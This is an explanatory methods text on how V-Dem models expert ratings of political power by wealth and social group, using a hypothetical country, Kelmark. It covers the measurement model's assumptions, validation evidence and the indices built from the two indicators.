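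V-Dem also sets a starting value for the latent score. It averages the ratings for a country and year, giving more weight to experts who say they are more confident, then subtracts the average for all countries and years and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose three experts rate a country 2, 2 and 3 with confidence levels of 90, 60 and 50. The weighted average is (2 × 90 + 2 × 60 + 3 × 50) / 200, or 2.25. If the average for all countries and years were 1.75 and the standard deviation 1, the starting value would be 0.5. This value is the mean of the score's prior distribution, whose variance is always 1, however closely the experts agree.

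A more common choice would be to start every country at zero. When Pemstein and colleagues tried this, it pulled countries with few links to others toward the middle of the scale. For example, all of V-Dem's experts on the Netherlands agreed that there were no political killings in 2013 and 2014, the only period on which they were unanimous. Yet the country's estimate on the indicator of freedom from political killings was lower for those years than for the years before. With the average rating as the starting value, 2013 and 2014 score highest.

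V-Dem also adjusts the starting value for two groups of experts who may use the scale differently: historians who rate the years before 1900, and newcomers who joined before v10 and rated only recent decades. Many of the historians rate more generously than other experts, probably because they compare countries with others of the same period, when most were less democratic. V-Dem calculates the average difference between these experts' ratings and those of experts who rated the full period since 1900, using years that both have rated. It shifts their ratings by this difference to compute the starting value, but uses their original ratings in the rest of the model.

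### How vignettes enter

The model treats an anchoring vignette almost like a real country in a single year. The vignette has its own latent score, and experts' ratings of it help to estimate their thresholds and reliability. But hundreds of experts may have rated the same vignette, including people who have not rated any of the same real countries.

V-Dem writes each vignette to fall near a particular threshold, so it spaces the vignettes' starting values evenly between −1.5 and 1.5. For four thresholds, the values are −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The invented Country A, which falls between a 2 and a 3 on the wealth indicator, would start at 0.5. If a Kelmark expert gives it a 2 while most experts elsewhere give it a 3, the model raises its estimate of that expert's third threshold.

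In lateral ratings, an expert covers several countries for one year. V-Dem copies each country and year rated this way, attaches everyone's ratings to the copy and treats it as a vignette. The ratings of the country's own experts therefore count twice when the model estimates their thresholds, once for the copy and once for the real country. Pemstein and colleagues acknowledge this flaw but see no other way to compare these experts with the lateral raters while keeping lateral ratings out of the country's score.

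### Combining the experts

If V-Dem knew what each expert perceived and how reliable each was, it could calculate a country's score by hand. Pemstein and colleagues give the formulas for this case. In slightly simpler notation, the latent score has a normal distribution with

> mean = (m + Σ βᵣpᵣ) / (1 + Σ βᵣ)
>
> variance = 1 / (1 + Σ βᵣ)

Here m is the starting value, pᵣ is the perception of expert r, βᵣ is that expert's reliability, and Σ is the sum over all experts who rated the country that year. The mean is a weighted average of the starting value, which has a weight of 1, and the experts' perceptions, each weighted by that expert's reliability. The variance is smaller when more experts take part and when they are more reliable.

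Suppose Kelmark's starting value is 0.2. Four experts with a reliability of 1 perceive −0.8, and a fifth with a reliability of 0.3 perceives 1.2. The mean is (0.2 − 3.2 + 0.36) / 5.3, or about −0.50, and the standard deviation is 0.43. If the fifth expert were as reliable as the others, the mean would be −0.30, so the lower reliability reduces that expert's influence on the mean but does not eliminate it.

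The printed formulas seem to contain a mistake. If an expert's errors have a standard deviation of 1/β, the usual rule for combining normal estimates gives a weight of β², not β. The correction makes no difference for experts with a reliability of 1, but it reduces the dissenter's weight in the example from 0.3 to 0.09 and moves the mean to −0.57. The published scores aren't affected, because V-Dem's program uses the probability formula instead.

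V-Dem has only the ratings, so the model must estimate the perceptions, thresholds, reliabilities and latent scores together. The program does this by simulation, drawing many sets of values that fit both the ratings and the priors and keeping 1,800 of them. The median of the 1,800 latent scores for a country and year becomes the country's score for that year, and their spread shows how uncertain that score is. The calculation takes from a couple of hours to several days for each indicator.

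The starting value matters most when there are few experts. If each expert has a reliability of 1, it has a sixth of the total weight when there are five experts and half when there is only one, as in most countries before 1900. The starting value is itself an average of the ratings, so a score based on one or two experts stays closer to a simple average.

### Treating unchanged years as one

Experts often judge a whole period at once and give every year in it the same rating. An expert who is wrong about one of those years is probably wrong about all of them in the same way. If the model treated each year as a separate judgment, it would overestimate the experts' reliability and report too little uncertainty. For example, on many indicators, every expert has given several northern European countries constant, high ratings since the Second World War. Counting each year separately would make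 it look as if the experts had independently agreed dozens of times.

V-Dem therefore treats as one observation any stretch of years in which no expert on the country changes a rating. Suppose five experts rate Kelmark from 1950 to 2025. Four give it a 2 throughout, and the fifth gives it a 2 through 1989 and a 3 from 1990. The model then has two observations, 1950–1989 and 1990–2025, instead of 76. Every year within a stretch gets the same score, so a gradual change has no effect until at least one expert moves to another category. If an expert reports a change partway through a year, a new stretch begins on that date, and that year's score is an average weighted by the number of days in each stretch.

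Until v10, a change in an expert's stated confidence also started a new observation. V-Dem dropped this rule because it made scores fluctuate for little benefit, especially in periods when many experts joined and left.

Merging also affects experts who rated only part of a stretch. If a sixth expert joined and rated Kelmark from 2005 to 2025, always with a 2, the model would treat that 2 as a rating for the whole stretch from 1990. Pemstein and colleagues defend this on the grounds that the experts who did rate those years saw no change. It also prevents a score from jumping just because someone has left. But Kelmark's score for 1990 now depends partly on a person who never rated that year.

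Pemstein and colleagues think their approach is probably too cautious. An expert who gives the same rating for 76 years may well have considered each decade separately, and that should count as more than one judgment. If so, V-Dem's published uncertainty could be too large. But experts' errors may carry over from one stretch to the next. The model doesn't account for this, which would make the published uncertainty too small.

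### Why V-Dem doesn't smooth scores over time

Most countries change little from one year to the next, so the previous year's score seems a natural starting value for the next one. Other researchers have built models that work this way, and these models produce smoother lines and smaller estimates of uncertainty. Pemstein and colleagues tried one version in which each year's score started from the previous year's, and another in which the estimates spread outward from the year with the best links to other countries.

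Both versions blurred sudden changes. Every expert put Germany in the lowest category for political killings during the Holocaust, but the country's high scores after the war pulled the estimates for those years upward. Pemstein and colleagues reduced the problem by exempting years in which the average rating moved by more than one category. However, they found no principled reason for that cutoff, and the exemptions weakened the links between countries.

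Another error was that scores drifted up or down in periods when no expert changed a rating. Some countries with low scores and few experts also got stuck in what Pemstein and colleagues call "death spirals". A year in the lowest category gave the preceding years such a low and firm starting value that they also ended up in that category, even when the experts had rated them higher.

These are good reasons not to smooth an indicator of political killings, which a government can begin within days. The case against smoothing is weaker for the wealth indicator, since the influence of wealthy people probably changes more slowly in most countries. But revolutions and land reforms can change it quickly. A drift that no expert reported would also especially mislead anyone trying to detect a slow shift in power.

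### Tests against simple averages

Nobody knows the true latent scores, so researchers can't check the model against them. Instead, they can invent true scores, simulate experts who rate them with errors, and see which method comes closest to the invented scores. Marquardt and Pemstein (2018), in *IRT Models for Expert-Coded Panel Data*, did this with the indicator of political killings. They used the average real ratings as the true scores and assigned the simulated experts to the same countries and years the real experts had covered.

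They then varied how much the experts differed. There were three levels of reliability:

- All experts had a β of 1.
- β varied with a standard deviation of 0.5.
- β varied with a standard deviation of 1, and about 18 percent of experts rated in the wrong direction.

Marquardt and Pemstein combined each of the three levels with seven patterns of strictness. In one pattern, all experts had the same thresholds. In the other six, an expert's thresholds all shifted by the same amount, varied separately, or varied separately but in the same direction, and these differences were either moderate or large. This gave 21 kinds of data, each simulated three times. On every data set, they compared a simple average with six item response models and with Aldrich–McKelvey scaling, an older method that assumes each expert shifts or stretches a common scale. Their main measure was the mean squared error,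 the average squared distance between the estimates and the true scores.

When experts were equally strict and equally reliable, the item response models did about as well as the average. As the differences grew, the models that estimated each expert's reliability did better than the average, and when reliability varied greatly, they also did much better than models that left it out. Marquardt and Pemstein recommend a model that estimates both thresholds and reliability for each expert, the type V-Dem uses. A simpler model, which shifts all of an expert's thresholds by the same amount, did better when experts differed enormously in strictness and each expert's thresholds really were shifted uniformly, a situation Marquardt and Pemstein consider unlikely. The simpler model was also slightly better when an expert's thresholds all differed from the norm in the same direction by large but unequal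 amounts.

The choice of method also affects the results for real data. For ratings of political killings, the correlation between the average and the six item response models ranged from 0.89 to 0.99. The methods therefore rank countries similarly overall but don't always agree on which of two similar countries scores higher. They agreed less where a country had fewer than five experts. The 95 percent intervals for the average often covered most of the scale and were wider than the models' intervals.

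Simulations of this kind can favor the method that shares their assumptions. The simulated experts in 2018 applied thresholds, as item response models assume, and experts on the same country tended to have similar standards. Marquardt and Pemstein (2021), in *Estimating latent traits from expert surveys*, therefore repeated the comparison with data that followed other assumptions about how experts choose their ratings. The average again did as well as the best models when experts made few errors, and worse when they made many. This time Aldrich–McKelvey scaling was about as accurate as item response models, provided that both assumed that experts on the same country had similar standards. Models without that assumption did poorly under most conditions, as did the median rating. The gain over averaging thus seems to come largely from pooling information within countries. Item response models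 still had the advantage that their intervals were often more likely to contain the true score.

Neither study tests V-Dem's current model exactly. For instance, the 2018 models started every country at zero. A more basic limit is that the simulated experts were right on average, and none of these methods could correct a mistake that most experts share.

### Weak links between countries

The model can easily compare two experts on Kelmark because they have rated the same country for many years. Comparing an expert on Kelmark with one on Brazil requires a chain of people or vignettes that connects them. Pemstein and colleagues consider the shortage of such links the most important weakness of their data.

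Marquardt and Pemstein measured how shared experts linked countries in the 2016 data on political killings, which came from 1,171 experts on 174 countries. The typical country shared an expert with 22 others, but 11 percent of countries had links to no more than five, and about 4 percent had none. Many of the links rested on lateral ratings for a single year. When each merged stretch of years is counted separately, the median stretch had direct links to only four other countries, and 18 percent of stretches had none.

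To see how much this matters, Marquardt and Pemstein (2018) repeated their simulations with two other patterns of expert coverage. In the first, each expert rated every year of every country they covered, so the average stretch had links to 24 other countries. All methods became more accurate, and the choice between them mattered less. In the second, no expert rated more than one country. The item response models still did better than the average of the ratings, but their errors remained substantial when experts differed greatly in strictness.

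The links have improved since 2016, mainly because V-Dem has added vignettes. Depending on the indicator, between one and three countries still have no links to the rest. For these, the model assumes that experts are about as strict as experts elsewhere. It assumes nearly the same wherever links are few, because it starts from an average of the raw ratings and has little data to adjust it. If Kelmark and an isolated neighbor distributed power in the same way, but the neighbor's experts were all half a category stricter, the scores would show most of that difference as real. Pemstein and colleagues therefore say that they can't rule out problems in comparing countries. Estimates of change within one country are more reliable, since mostly the same people have rated the years before and after.

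The model assumes that each expert uses a single set of thresholds for an indicator in every country and year, which may not be true even within one country. If Kelmark's experts became more critical of wealth after a scandal and lowered their ratings while the facts stayed the same, its estimates would show that power had become less equal. Pemstein and colleagues mention a related problem, that an expert may apply different standards to different countries, and they are looking for ways to handle it.

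The model also holds each expert's reliability constant within an indicator. *IRT models for expert-coded panel data* (Marquardt and Pemstein 2017), an earlier version of their study, found that experts on political killings had rated about two countries on average, but one had rated 27. An expert is unlikely to know 27 countries equally well. The 2018 version adds that some countries may be harder to judge, and so attract fewer experts, who make larger errors. A model with one β per expert would then understate the uncertainty for the countries people know least about.

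Scores can also depend heavily on one person where experts are few. Suppose all experts have a reliability of 1 and one of them starts to perceive Kelmark one unit lower. By the formula for the mean, the score falls by 0.14 if there are five other experts and by 0.20 if there are three. The actual drop would be somewhat larger, because the starting value also falls. Pemstein and colleagues say the best remedy is to recruit more experts and keep them longer. They are also studying whether experts could compare pairs of cases and say which ranks higher. This may be easier than choosing a category, and it could connect countries that nobody feels able to rate together.

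## The published scores and the indices built from them

V-Dem publishes each indicator in three versions, each with a lower and an upper bound, so the wealth indicator has nine numbers for every country and year. V-Dem also uses this indicator in several broader indices, where a change in the power of wealthy people is harder to see.

### Three versions of each score

In the data files, the latent score has the indicator's plain name, v2pepwrses for wealth and v2pepwrsoc for social groups. Coppedge and colleagues say that these scores typically lie between −5 and 5. They recommend this version for most statistical work, including the study of trends. However, a reader can't tell from the score which of the five answers describes a country. If Kelmark has a latent score of 0.2 on the wealth indicator, the reader knows only that power there is slightly more equal than in the average country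 and year.

The version with the suffix _ord gives the category in which a typical expert would most likely place the country. With the thresholds from the earlier example (−1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5) and a reliability of 1, a latent score of 0.2 falls in category 2. This version suits statements such as "in 2025, Kelmark's wealthy had a very strong hold on power". It is a poor guide to trends, because Kelmark's latent score could fall from 0.4 to −0.4 without changing the category, while a further fall to −0.6 would lower the category by one.

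The version with the suffix _osp maps the latent score back to the scale from 0 to 4 but keeps the decimals. V-Dem multiplies each category by the probability that a typical expert would choose it and adds up the results. For Kelmark the sum is

> 0 × 0.045 + 1 × 0.197 + 2 × 0.376 + 3 × 0.285 + 4 × 0.097 ≈ 2.19

Equal steps on the latent scale don't produce equal steps here. The same thresholds give these values:

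| Latent score | Mapped to 0–4 | Rise from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 1.25 | |
| 0.2 | 2.19 | 0.94 |
| 1.2 | 3.09 | 0.90 |
| 2.2 | 3.71 | 0.62 |
| 3.2 | 3.95 | 0.24 |

Near the top, a typical expert is almost certain to choose a 4, so a further rise in the latent score barely changes the expected rating. A further fall near the bottom also has little effect. In real data the thresholds are also unevenly spaced, so the steps in the middle are unequal too.

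Coppedge and colleagues therefore recommend this version mainly for illustration. It works well in a chart for general readers, who can compare 2.19 with the wording of the categories. It usually correlates with the latent score at 0.98 or higher, so most analyses will give much the same results with either. Anyone who uses it in a statistical analysis is still supposed to confirm the result with the latent score.

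### The 68 percent interval

The bounds around each score contain 68 percent of the probability in the model's estimate. If the probabilities follow a normal distribution, this is one standard deviation on either side. Suppose five experts with a reliability of 1 rate Kelmark. The variance formula in the previous section gives a standard deviation of about 0.41, so the interval around a score of 0.2 runs from −0.21 to 0.61, or roughly 1.8 to 2.6 on the 0–4 scale.

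Even if all the model's assumptions are correct, the true score has about a one in three chance of lying outside the interval. Many studies in political science report 95 percent intervals, which are about twice as wide. For Kelmark, such an interval would run from about −0.6 to 1.0. A reader who takes V-Dem's bounds for 95 percent bounds will think the scores are much more precise than they are. V-Dem also publishes the full set of simulated scores, so researchers can calculate an interval of any width.

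### The equal access index

V-Dem combines the wealth, group and gender indicators into the equal access index by factor analysis, which estimates a single underlying quantity that would explain why several measures rise and fall together. Measures that follow this quantity more closely get more weight. To account for uncertainty in the indicator scores, V-Dem repeats the analysis 600 times with different simulated scores for each indicator. It then converts the result to a scale from 0 to 1 with Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, so a factor score of zero becomes 0.5.

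For each indicator, V-Dem (2026) reports a uniqueness value, which is the variance that the indicator does not share with the others in the index. The values for v16 are 0.454 for wealth, 0.479 for social groups and 0.574 for gender. Latent scores have a total variance of approximately 1, so these values can be read as shares, and almost half of the variation in the wealth indicator is unrelated to what the three indicators have in common.

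Some of that unshared variation is error, and some is real, since a country can have as many women as men in its cabinet while a few donors write its tax laws. The three kinds of equality are less closely correlated than the components of some other indices. V-Dem's eight indicators of freedom of expression, for example, all have uniqueness values between 0.29 and 0.36. These uniqueness values cover all countries and years together, so they mostly reflect long-standing differences between countries and may be a poor guide to whether the three equality indicators change at the same time within one country.

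The uniqueness values show roughly how much each indicator counts. In a textbook factor analysis of standardized measures, the weight of a measure with uniqueness u is

> weight = (√(1 − u) / u) / (1 + Σ (1 − u) / u)

where Σ is the sum over all the measures in the index. This gives weights of about 0.40 for wealth, 0.37 for social groups and 0.28 for gender. V-Dem's own procedure may differ a little from the textbook version. By these figures, a fall of 1 in the latent score for wealth lowers the factor score by 0.40, and a rise of about 1.1 in the group score or 1.4 in the gender score would cancel it out. A country could thus hand more power to the rich while including more of its minorities, and its equal access index would not move.

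### The egalitarian democracy index

One level up, V-Dem combines equal access with two other indices to form the egalitarian component:

- The equal protection index is about whether social classes and social groups enjoy the same civil liberties.
- The equal distribution of resources index covers education, health care, and whether governments spend on everyone or on favored groups.

The wealth indicator is now one of ten, and the other nine can all change independently of it. The egalitarian component leaves out elections, which V-Dem brings in at the last step. With P for the electoral democracy index and E for the egalitarian component, both between 0 and 1, the egalitarian democracy index is

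> 0.25 P^1.585 + 0.25 E + 0.5 P^1.585 E

The formula is a compromise between two views of democracy, which V-Dem weights equally. The index should add elections and equality if they can partly replace each other, but multiply them if each is worth little without the other. Under the compromise, a perfectly equal country without any electoral democracy gets 0.25, and so does a perfect electoral democracy without any equality.

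Coppedge and colleagues chose the exponent so that a country with P = 0.5 and E = 1 would score 0.5, because countries above about 0.5 on the electoral index tend to count as democracies in a minimal sense. To produce that score, P raised to the exponent must equal one third when P is 0.5, which gives an exponent of 1.585. They call the formula tentative, and a different target score would give a different exponent.

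Suppose Kelmark has P = 0.8, so that P^1.585 is 0.702. If its egalitarian component, E, is 0.7, the index is 0.176 + 0.175 + 0.246, or about 0.60. If E falls by 0.1 to 0.6, the index falls by about 0.06 to 0.54. In a less democratic country with P = 0.3, the same fall in E would lower the index by only 0.03.

These steps can be used to trace a change in the wealth indicator through the indices built from it. In the earlier example, Kelmark's latent score fell from 0.2 to −0.8 when its rich families took over schools and local roads. The table below assumes a starting factor score of 0.5, the approximate weight of 0.40, and no other changes. It also assumes that V-Dem takes a simple average of the three parts of the egalitarian component, as it does for the liberal one.

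| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth indicator, latent score | 0.20 | −0.80 | −1.00 |
| Wealth indicator, mapped to 0–4 | 2.19 | 1.25 | −0.94 |
| Factor score for equal access | 0.50 | 0.10 | −0.40 |
| Equal access index | 0.69 | 0.54 | −0.15 |
| Egalitarian component | 0.70 | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| Egalitarian democracy index | 0.60 | 0.57 | −0.03 |

Kelmark's score on the wealth indicator has fallen by almost a quarter of the 0-to-4 scale. Its egalitarian democracy index has fallen by 3 percent of its range, so someone who looked only at that index would hardly notice that ordinary people in Kelmark had lost most of their remaining influence.

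In a real country, other things would probably change too. If the rich families also bought the main newspapers and silenced their critics, experts would lower their ratings of media freedom, which is part of P. A fall in P from 0.8 to 0.75 would lower the index from 0.57 to 0.53, a larger drop than the entire fall in the wealth indicator caused. The egalitarian democracy index is therefore useful for describing how democratic and equal a country is overall, but a fall in it could have many causes, and a change in the political power of wealthy people is among the hardest to detect from it.

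### The exclusion indices

V-Dem also uses the two indicators in a set of indices on exclusion, which it defines as people being unable to use services or take part in public life because of their identity or the group they belong to. Higher index values mean more exclusion, so the indices run in the opposite direction to the indicators. The index for socioeconomic groups combines five measures by factor analysis, and the one for social groups combines the equivalent five. The measures' uniqueness values in v16 are as follows.

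| Measure | Exclusion by socioeconomic group | Exclusion by social group |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | 0.601 | 0.511 |
| Civil liberties | 0.473 | 0.522 |
| Access to public services | 0.364 | 0.409 |
| Access to state business opportunities | 0.324 | 0.306 |
| Access to state jobs | 0.276 | 0.298 |

The wealth indicator has the same scores in the socioeconomic index as in the equal access index, but its uniqueness is higher (0.601 instead of 0.454) because uniqueness depends on which other indicators are included. The three questions on access to services, jobs and contracts resemble one another, so they largely determine what the five measures have in common. By the textbook formula, the wealth indicator has a weight of only about 0.11 in the socioeconomic index, a third of the weight of access to state jobs. This weighting makes sense for an index of exclusion, since a poor person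 who can't get a civil service job is excluded in a concrete way. But the index would barely change if donors gained control over tax policy while the civil service kept hiring fairly.

The exclusion indices are also out of date. They end in 2023, although V-Dem's overview of v16 still lists them. *The Global State of Democracy Indices Codebook* (Tufis and Hudson 2026) states that V-Dem provided no values for 2024 or 2025. The wealth and group indicators themselves run to 2025, so anyone studying those two years has to use them directly or through the equal access index.

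### Who else uses the scores

V-Dem's license lets anyone adapt and republish the data, and several organizations do. Many people will see the indicators in one of these adapted versions, which can differ significantly from the original.

The website Our World in Data shows the group indicator for 1789 to 2025. It extends V-Dem's series by giving today's countries the values of the states they once belonged to. Bangladesh, for instance, has India's values before 1947 and Pakistan's from 1947 to 1970. A researcher who treated these as separate observations would count the same expert ratings more than once. The website gives the indicator's name as v2pepwrsoc, without a suffix, which in V-Dem's files means the latent score. On that scale, a value of 1 means that power is considerably more equal than average, but because the five answer categories appear alongside it, a reader could easily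 think it means that a minority coalition monopolizes power. The site also carries some of the indices, including the *Equal resource distribution index (central estimate)* (2026), the part of the egalitarian component that deals with education, health care and government spending. WeSISpedia also lists the wealth indicator in its latent form.

International IDEA, an intergovernmental organization in Stockholm that supports democracy, changes the data much more. Its Global State of Democracy Indices cover 174 countries from 1975 to 2025. Tufis and Hudson sort the scores on each indicator into 20 bands, each containing 5 percent of the values, and then combine them with other measures. The wealth indicator goes into an index of economic equality, along with income inequality and other measures. The group indicator goes into an index of social group equality.

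The bands affect which changes are visible. If latent scores followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a band in the middle would be only about 0.13 wide, while the top band would include every score above 1.64. A country near the average could then change bands after a tiny change in its score, but one that fell from 2.6 to 1.7 would stay in the top band.

The wealth indicator also enters International IDEA's index of economic equality twice, once directly and once as part of V-Dem's index of exclusion by socioeconomic group. Because the exclusion index stops in 2023, Tufis and Hudson reuse that year's value for 2024 and 2025. If wealthy people gained power in 2025, only the direct copy of the indicator would reflect it. V-Dem's original latent scores are better for studying recent changes in who has power.

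## How the scores have been validated

A measure is reliable if repeated measurements of the same thing give nearly the same result, and valid if it captures what it claims to capture. V-Dem's model uses only the experts' ratings, so it can estimate their reliability but not their validity, since consistent ratings can still be wrong. Evidence on validity has to come from other sources, and V-Dem reports less of it for the wealth and group indicators than for its better-known measures.

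### Agreement and accuracy

Adding experts who all lack the same information can make a score look more certain without making it more accurate. Suppose Kelmark's true latent score on the wealth indicator is −0.8, because a few rich families settle tax policy at private dinners. None of the five experts knows about the dinners, and on average they perceive a score of 0.2. If each has a reliability of 1, the published score will be close to 0.2, with a 68 percent interval from −0.21 to 0.61, and the true score will be 2.4 standard deviations below it. If V-Dem recruited fifteen more experts who hadn't heard of the dinners either, the interval would shrink to about −0.02 to 0.42, and the true score would be 4.6 standard deviations below the published one.

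An expert who had attended the dinners would rate Kelmark lower than the others do, but the model would attribute the difference to strictness or poor reliability. Coppedge and colleagues regard the low weight given to apparently unreliable experts as a safeguard, because it limits how much one person's odd ratings can affect a score based on five or more experts. It works well against carelessness, but the model can't distinguish a careless expert from one who knows more than her colleagues.

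An error that experts share does less harm if it is the same everywhere. If every expert overrated equality by the same amount, the scores would stay about the same, because zero is roughly the world average. Shared errors do more harm when they vary between countries, periods or kinds of influence. For example, experts probably notice campaign donations, which many countries require parties to disclose, more easily than private lobbying. If so, countries where the rich mainly lobby will score as more equal than countries where they mainly donate, even if the rich are equally powerful in both.

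### A framework from the corruption data

McMann, Pemstein and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Data Quality*, set out a procedure for checking measures of this kind. They wrote it for people who use data as well as for those who produce it, because users had little guidance on how to judge an existing measure. It has three parts:

- Content validity, or whether the questions cover the whole concept and nothing else.
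- The data generation process, or whether the way the project collects and combines ratings introduces errors.
- Convergent validity, or whether the scores agree with other measures of the same thing.

McMann and colleagues applied this validation procedure to V-Dem's corruption measures and found both advantages and disadvantages compared with other corruption data. Corruption suits the procedure well because many organizations measure it. The paper's online appendix lists the alternatives, with the source of each, the years it covers and whose corruption it measures. V-Dem's researchers have also assessed the indices of electoral democracy and civil society in this way.

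The power indicators have received less attention. To support their statement that V-Dem's data perform well in validation tests, Coppedge and colleagues cite four studies, on subnational democracy, corruption, egalitarian democracy and electoral democracy. The egalitarian democracy study examines an index that includes both power indicators, but none of the four is about either indicator alone.

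V-Dem did some of the work on content validity while developing its questions. Project managers began drafting questions in 2009, and the team reviewed them together over two years. In the 2011 pilot, more than 120 experts rated twelve countries, one easy and one hard case from each of six regions, and produced about 450,000 ratings. The team then revised the questions and consulted scholars outside the project. This process should catch questions that make no sense to experts, but the group indicator still has no category for a single majority group that holds all the power.

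A stricter test would be to ask experts how they arrived at their answers. Survey researchers do this in interviews where people explain aloud what they took a question to mean. On the wealth question, V-Dem could find out whether experts were thinking of the richest tenth or a few hundred families, and how they weighed turnout against control of tax law. If experts on the same country were answering different questions, their agreement on a 2 would be weak evidence that the score is accurate.

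Evidence about how the data are produced carries over more easily from one indicator to another, because V-Dem recruits experts and combines their ratings in much the same way for all of them. For example, after each update, V-Dem's staff, principal investigators, project managers and regional managers compare the new estimates with the previous release and look for results that seem wrong. This check is good at finding sudden jumps caused by mistakes in the data, but much weaker at finding an error that experts have shared for decades, because the previous release contains that error too.

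### Which experts are reliable

In *What makes experts reliable?* (2019), Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues tested whether the model rates some kinds of experts as more reliable than others. One worry was that it might penalize groups in the minority. Most of V-Dem's experts are men, so if women perceived some aspect of politics differently but were just as likely to be right, the model could treat their disagreement with the majority as random error and give them less weight.

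Researchers randomly chose six of V-Dem's 121 ordinal, expert-coded indicators, drawing one of them from the indicators on women. The six cover women's freedom of discussion, oversight of the executive by bodies other than parliament, the autonomy of opposition parties, whether officials give reasons for their decisions, a state's independence from other states, and the harassment of journalists. For each indicator, the researchers used regression to relate the experts' reliability to their personal traits and to how they filled in the survey, adjusting for the countries and years each expert had rated.

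| Characteristic of the expert | Relationship with reliability |
|---|---|
| Varies ratings more | Higher for all six indicators |
| More confident on average | Higher for five, none for one |
| Calls Sweden undemocratic or North Korea democratic | Lower for four, slightly higher for two |
| Has rated more countries | Lower for three, higher for one, none for two |
| Lives outside the country | No consistent relationship |
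| Is a woman | No consistent relationship |

Most of these relationships were small compared with the uncertainty in the reliability estimates. Marquardt and colleagues conclude that such models are a relatively safe way to combine ratings, and the result for women supports that. The result for people living abroad is compatible with the finding that domestic experts rate more harshly, because harshness affects an expert's thresholds, not their reliability.

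This study measures an expert's reliability by agreement with other experts on the same cases. Confident experts could agree more because they know more or because they rely on the same sources. On the wealth question, an expert with low confidence may be the one who best understands how much influence is hidden.

Neither power indicator was among the six, and the results may not extend to them. Marquardt and colleagues found that the distribution of reliability varies substantially by question, and that the country and year also matter a great deal. Repeating the study for the wealth and group indicators should be fairly easy with the expert-level data V-Dem publishes.

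### The egalitarian democracy index

*Democracy for All* (Sigman and Lindberg 2018) developed the idea of egalitarian democracy that V-Dem's index is meant to capture. It defines egalitarian democracy as a regime that protects everyone's rights equally in practice, distributes resources so that all citizens can participate meaningfully in politics, and enables all individuals and social groups to influence government. Sigman and Lindberg used factor analysis to build indices from ten V-Dem indicators, including the two on wealth and social groups.

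Under the definition, the power indicators clearly belong to the concept, which is evidence of content validity. The fit isn't perfect, though, because *Democracy for All* describes an environment in which people can influence politics, while the answer categories of the wealth question describe how much power each group actually has. If poor citizens could easily organize but chose not to, they might have little power despite being able to influence politics.

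Factor analysis can also show whether indicators that should be related are related. According to the uniqueness values for v16, the wealth indicator shares 0.546 of its variance with the common factor, the group indicator 0.521 and the gender indicator 0.426. If that factor is the only thing they have in common, the correlation between any two of them is the square root of the product of their shares:

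> wealth and group: √(0.546 × 0.521) ≈ 0.53
>
> wealth and gender: √(0.546 × 0.426) ≈ 0.48
>
> group and gender: √(0.521 × 0.426) ≈ 0.47

Correlations of this size suggest that the three indicators are related, but that experts don't simply give a country the same rating on all three.

But this is a weak test. A one-factor model with three indicators has three loadings to estimate and only three correlations to reproduce, so it will fit almost any set of moderate positive correlations exactly. A good fit therefore doesn't show that the three indicators measure one thing. V-Dem asks more questions about corruption, so McMann and colleagues could compare the fit of a one-factor model with several alternatives.

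The correlations may also come partly from the experts. All three questions are in the political equality survey, so the same people usually answer them. V-Dem put this survey in a cluster with those on civil society and the media, and suggested that each expert complete at least one full cluster (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2018, *The Methodology of Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem)*). An expert who thinks well of a country in general may rate it generously on all of these subjects, which psychologists call a halo effect.

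Researchers could measure the halo effect with the individual ratings that V-Dem publishes. For each country, they would take the wealth ratings from half of the experts and the group ratings from the other half. After allowing for the extra noise from using fewer raters, a correlation between the two indicators that stayed near 0.5 would reflect differences between the countries. A drop to 0.2 would mean that most of the original correlation came from individual experts rating everything high or everything low.

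### Polity and Freedom House

V-Dem's most impressive figures on convergent validity are for its electoral democracy index. Coppedge and colleagues report that the index has a correlation of 0.85 with Polity, which rates how leaders come to power, how openly people can compete for it and what limits the chief executive. Its correlation with Freedom House's political rights ratings is 0.90. The index therefore shares 72 percent of its variance (the correlation squared) with Polity and 81 percent with Freedom House.

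V-Dem's electoral democracy index combines freedom of association, clean elections, freedom of expression, elected officials and the right to vote. It does not include either power indicator. Kelmark could do well on all five components if its rich families won honest elections with expensive campaigns. It would then score high on both that index and Polity, but still deserve a 2 on the wealth indicator.

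The wealth indicator is linked to Polity, but the link appears to be much weaker than a correlation of 0.9, which would suggest that experts were rating how democratic a country is in general instead of the power of the wealthy. *Poor and Powerless* estimates by regression that moving from the bottom to the top of Polity's 20-point range is associated with a rise of about 0.94 standard deviations in the wealth indicator, if other conditions stay the same. The highest and lowest countries in that study are over four standard deviations apart.

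The correlations provide some indirect support for the power indicators, because V-Dem uses the same recruitment criteria and the same type of model for many of the questions behind the electoral index. If the results for that index had been poor, there would be little reason to trust the power indicators. But elections and censorship usually leave more public evidence than a tax bill that never reaches parliament, so good results for the electoral index don't guarantee that the power indicators are accurate.

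Coppedge and colleagues doubt the validity of some of the standard indices, and they think only a few are close enough in concept and level of detail to provide a plausible test of V-Dem's scores. Polity and Freedom House also rely on people's judgments. If coders for all three projects learn about a country from similar news reports, they can agree with one another and make the same mistakes.

### The group indicator and Ethnic Power Relations

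The most natural outside source for checking the group indicator is the Ethnic Power Relations dataset. It identifies the politically relevant ethnic groups in each country and records whether each one rules alone, shares executive power or has no part in it. Researchers can use these records to calculate the share of the population in excluded groups and compare it with V-Dem's score.

V-Dem's categories don't correspond closely to the size of the excluded population. Kelmark's three language groups, which make up 55, 30 and 15 percent of its population, can illustrate this.

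| Who holds all the power | Excluded share | V-Dem category |
|---|---|---|
| Plains, hills and coast together | 0% | 3 or 4 |
| Plains and hills | 15% | 2 |
| Plains and coast | 30% | 2 |
| Plains alone | 45% | No exact match, probably 2 |
| Hills and coast | 55% | 1 |
| Hills alone | 70% | 0 |
| Coast alone | 85% | 0 |

The two measures rank these cases similarly, but the correlation between the measures would be below 1 even if neither project made any errors.

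V-Dem and the Ethnic Power Relations data also differ in scope. V-Dem's definition of a social group includes regions and castes, which an ethnic classification may leave out or divide differently. Its experts consider voting, associations and influence over the agenda as well as a share in the executive. Suppose the coastal people of Kelmark have two ministers, but officials ignore their complaints and parliament never debates their proposals. The Ethnic Power Relations data would classify them as sharing power, while V-Dem's experts might conclude that they have almost none.

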